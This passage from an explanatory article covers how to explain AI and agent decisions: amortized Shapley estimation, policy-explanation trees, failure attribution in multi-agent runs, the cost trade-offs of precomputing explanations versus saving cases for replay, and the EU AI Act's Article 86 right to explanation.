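Jethani and colleagues also tested the accuracy of FastSHAP's explanations. On four datasets of tabular data, such as census records, they compared the network's estimates with nearly exact Shapley values. Other methods needed at least 200 evaluations of the model per case to match its accuracy. The researchers had no exact values for photographs, so they hid or revealed the parts that each method ranked highest. FastSHAP was the best at finding parts whose removal changed the classification, but a version of KernelSHAP was better at finding parts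 that were enough on their own to produce the classification.

### Learning from cheap estimates

An agent makes this kind of training harder, because a single value of v(S) can take many runs to measure. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that a network can learn from rough estimates, as long as their errors have no consistent direction. Let a be the correct value, b the bias of the estimates, σ² their variance, and p the network's prediction. The average squared difference between the prediction and an estimate ã is

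$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tilde a)^2\big] = (p-a-b)^2+\sigma^2$$

The variance adds the same amount whatever the network predicts, so the best prediction is a + b. If the bias is 0, the best prediction is the correct value, even if every individual estimate is wrong. If the estimates are biased, the network learns the bias too, and more data won't remove it.

For the shop, running a ticket 10 times with the sentence about the colleague and 10 times without it gives an estimate of the sentence's effect with a standard error of 18 percentage points. If 1,000 tickets had the same true effect, averaging their estimates would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points. Real tickets differ, so the network also has to learn which ones are alike. At $0.47 per run, the price in the earlier 60-step example, these 20,000 runs would cost $9,400. Using 100 runs per version of each ticket would cost $94,000.

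The choice of measure also matters because KL divergence estimates are too high on average, so a network trained on estimates from few runs would exaggerate small effects. The estimated difference between two refund rates doesn't have this bias.

Covert and colleagues trained a network on Shapley values that KernelSHAP had estimated from as few as 512 samples per image. The network's predictions were much more accurate than those estimates. Another task was to estimate how much each training image contributes to a classifier's accuracy. With only five samples per image, the estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with nearly exact values, while the trained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81. An estimator with a known bias gave poor results, as the formula predicts.

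Very noisy estimates can prevent learning, and it is hard to predict how much computing the method will need to reach a given accuracy. All the tests used image or tabular data, so they don't show how well a network could pool the results of long agent runs.

### Advance work for agents

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested a method on simulated agents that builds a decision tree in advance, once per agent, to imitate the agent's policy. The software records what the agent does in many situations and fits a tree to the record. It then lets the tree act, adds the agent's own choices in the situations the tree reaches, and fits the tree again. When someone asks about an action, the software finds the branch that leads to it, and a language model puts the branch into words.

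In one simulation, an agent clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. When it moves east, it might be exploring a new room or heading for rubble. If the branch contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the agent is probably exploring. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such ambiguous moves by an exploring agent when it had the branch, and in none when it had either a sample of the agent's past actions or no information about the agent's behaviour.

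In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next action more accurately with these explanations than without any. Their accuracy was not significantly different with explanations written by a human expert. But participants gave similar ratings to explanations based on past actions, which helped them less, and they couldn't reliably spot false statements. A company that chooses its explanation method by customer ratings could therefore choose the wrong one.

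These agents followed hand-written rules so that the researchers would know the true reasons for their actions. A tree can probably copy such rules more easily than it can copy a neural network's policy. The tree also needs structured facts as input, not images. An ordinary tree gives one action for each situation, so an agent that pays a refund in 40% of runs would look like one that always refuses. The shop would need a tree that gives the probability of each action. Even then, the tree would show which facts are correlated with refunds, but not necessarily which ones cause them.

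*AgenTracer* addresses failed runs of language-model agents and does its compute-heavy replays in advance. For each failed run, a language model that has the correct answer proposes a better first action, and the software replays the rest. If the run still fails, the software repeats this with the second step, and so on until a replay succeeds. The step changed in that replay becomes the run's label. For successful runs, the software corrupts a random step and labels it if the new run fails. This produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems.

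A small model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to identify the labelled agent and step from the log alone. An answer one step away from the labelled step received 61% of the step reward, and an answer two steps away received 14%. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar system, AEGIS, which produces its labels by injecting errors into successful runs.

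Because the software replays each step only once, it can, like CausalFlow, wrongly identify a step as the cause of a failure when the replay succeeds by chance. If 10% of continuations succeed whatever the correction, the search has a 41% chance of stopping at one of the first five steps because of a chance success. The error always favours early steps, so it won't average out over more runs. Placebo runs would reduce it, but every label would require more computation.

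On new runs labelled in the same way, the trained model found the right step in 19% of coding failures, 58% of maths failures and 36% of failures on general tasks. Its feedback still raised the scores of three multi-agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2%. Advice can help an agent without identifying the exact step where it went wrong, so this improvement is not evidence that the explanations were correct.

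### When the advance work pays

If the advance work costs F, an on-demand explanation costs d and a prepared one costs a, the advance work pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{d-a}$$

requests. Suppose the shop spends $50,000 on a fast model, an experiment on demand costs $100, and the fast model's answers cost almost nothing. The break-even point is then 500 requests. If the alternative is resampling every step of a 60-step run for $1,445, it is only 35. If the alternative is asking the agent to explain itself for 12 cents, it is over 400,000.

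Requests that the prepared method can't answer raise the average cost a. If 28% of all requests still need a $100 experiment, as with POEM's handwritten letters, a is $28 and the break-even point rises to 694. If a random tenth of the fast model's answers are checked by experiment to estimate how often it is wrong, a is $10 and the break-even point is only 556.

Preparing n full explanations in advance can save compute overall only if more than n requests follow, because each request saves at most the compute needed for one explanation. For example, Qwen3-8B was trained to predict its own behaviour using 28,330 CHIVE investigations. Running them only to save compute on later investigations would make sense only if people were going to ask more than 28,330 questions. Using noisy labels that each take less compute than a full explanation can lower this number.

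The shop may also replace its agent's model before reaching the break-even point. If r is the number of requests per month and L is the model's average remaining life in months, the advance work saves money on average only if

$$rL(d-a) > F$$

At 40 requests a month, 500 requests take 12.5 months. If the shop has a 5% chance of replacing the model each month, the model lasts 20 months on average and receives about 800 requests. The average gain is then $30,000, but the shop still has a 47% chance of replacing the model before the 500th request. If the monthly chance is 10%, the model receives about 400 requests on average, and the shop loses $10,000 on average.

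The old work can still be useful after the agent's model is replaced. The shop could run 100 new experiments for $10,000 and check whether the fast model still predicts their results. It should do the same after changing the refund rules or the agent's tools, since either change can make stored explanations outdated even if the agent's model stays the same. Customers may also change, and Russo and colleagues suggest that a rise in requests without a match could warn of a change in the incoming data.

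### Saving the case until someone asks

If few people ask for explanations, the shop can save what an experiment would need and run it only when someone asks. For each decision, it would keep the agent's full context, the relevant database records, the rules in force that day, and the versions of the model and software. To replay a run exactly, it would also need the random draws. The 14,000-token transcript of a 60-step run takes up about 50 kilobytes, so a million such transcripts would take up about 50 gigabytes. Files and databases can take much more space, although a system such as DeltaBox stores only what has changed.

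Suppose the shop makes a million decisions and 300 customers ask for an explanation. Running experiments for those 300 would cost $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 fast model. Running them for every decision in advance would cost $100 million.

Saving a case also makes it possible to answer questions that nobody foresaw. With a saved ticket, the shop can delete a sentence, change a rule or replace a tool, depending on what the customer asks, and rerun the agent. FastSHAP's network estimates only how much each part of an image contributed to a classification, so it can't be used to find out what would have happened if the image had contained something else.

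The disadvantage is that an experiment can take minutes, even when its continuations run in parallel. That is too long for a passenger who wants to know why a car is braking. POEM's 13 to 51 seconds would also be too slow, although Russo and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as a possible use. A model like FastSHAP would be fast enough, and engineers could examine the saved state later if the braking led to an accident.

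Saved cases also contain what customers wrote and bought, so the shop has to protect them for as long as it keeps them. If the shop uses a store of explanations and answers one customer by showing the most similar earlier case, it may reveal something about another customer. POEM avoids showing stored images by generating artificial ones. A trained network doesn't need the original cases to answer requests, so the shop can delete them after training, but then it can't use them to check a disputed answer.

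### A right that begins after the decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation after a decision has affected them. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

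The right applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, so a rejected loan applicant could have it, but a customer denied a refund on headphones normally would not.

Article 86 formally applies already, because the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 and the exceptions in the amended *Article 113* don't mention Article 86. But it is unclear whether anyone can use it before 2 December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from that date. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the obligations on these systems.

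Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), high-risk systems that were in use before the rules took effect fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 86 doesn't require experiments or set a deadline for the answer. A lender could respond with a prepared list of the factors that usually matter most, but that list may be wrong for a particular applicant. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who believes a gap in employment caused the rejection would need to know whether the result would have been different without the gap. The lender can test this if it has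 saved the application and can still run the same model.

A lender can save an application more easily than it can keep access to a rented model, which the provider may withdraw before the applicant asks for an explanation. Once the provider announces the withdrawal, the lender could run experiments on the rejected applications that people seem most likely to dispute.
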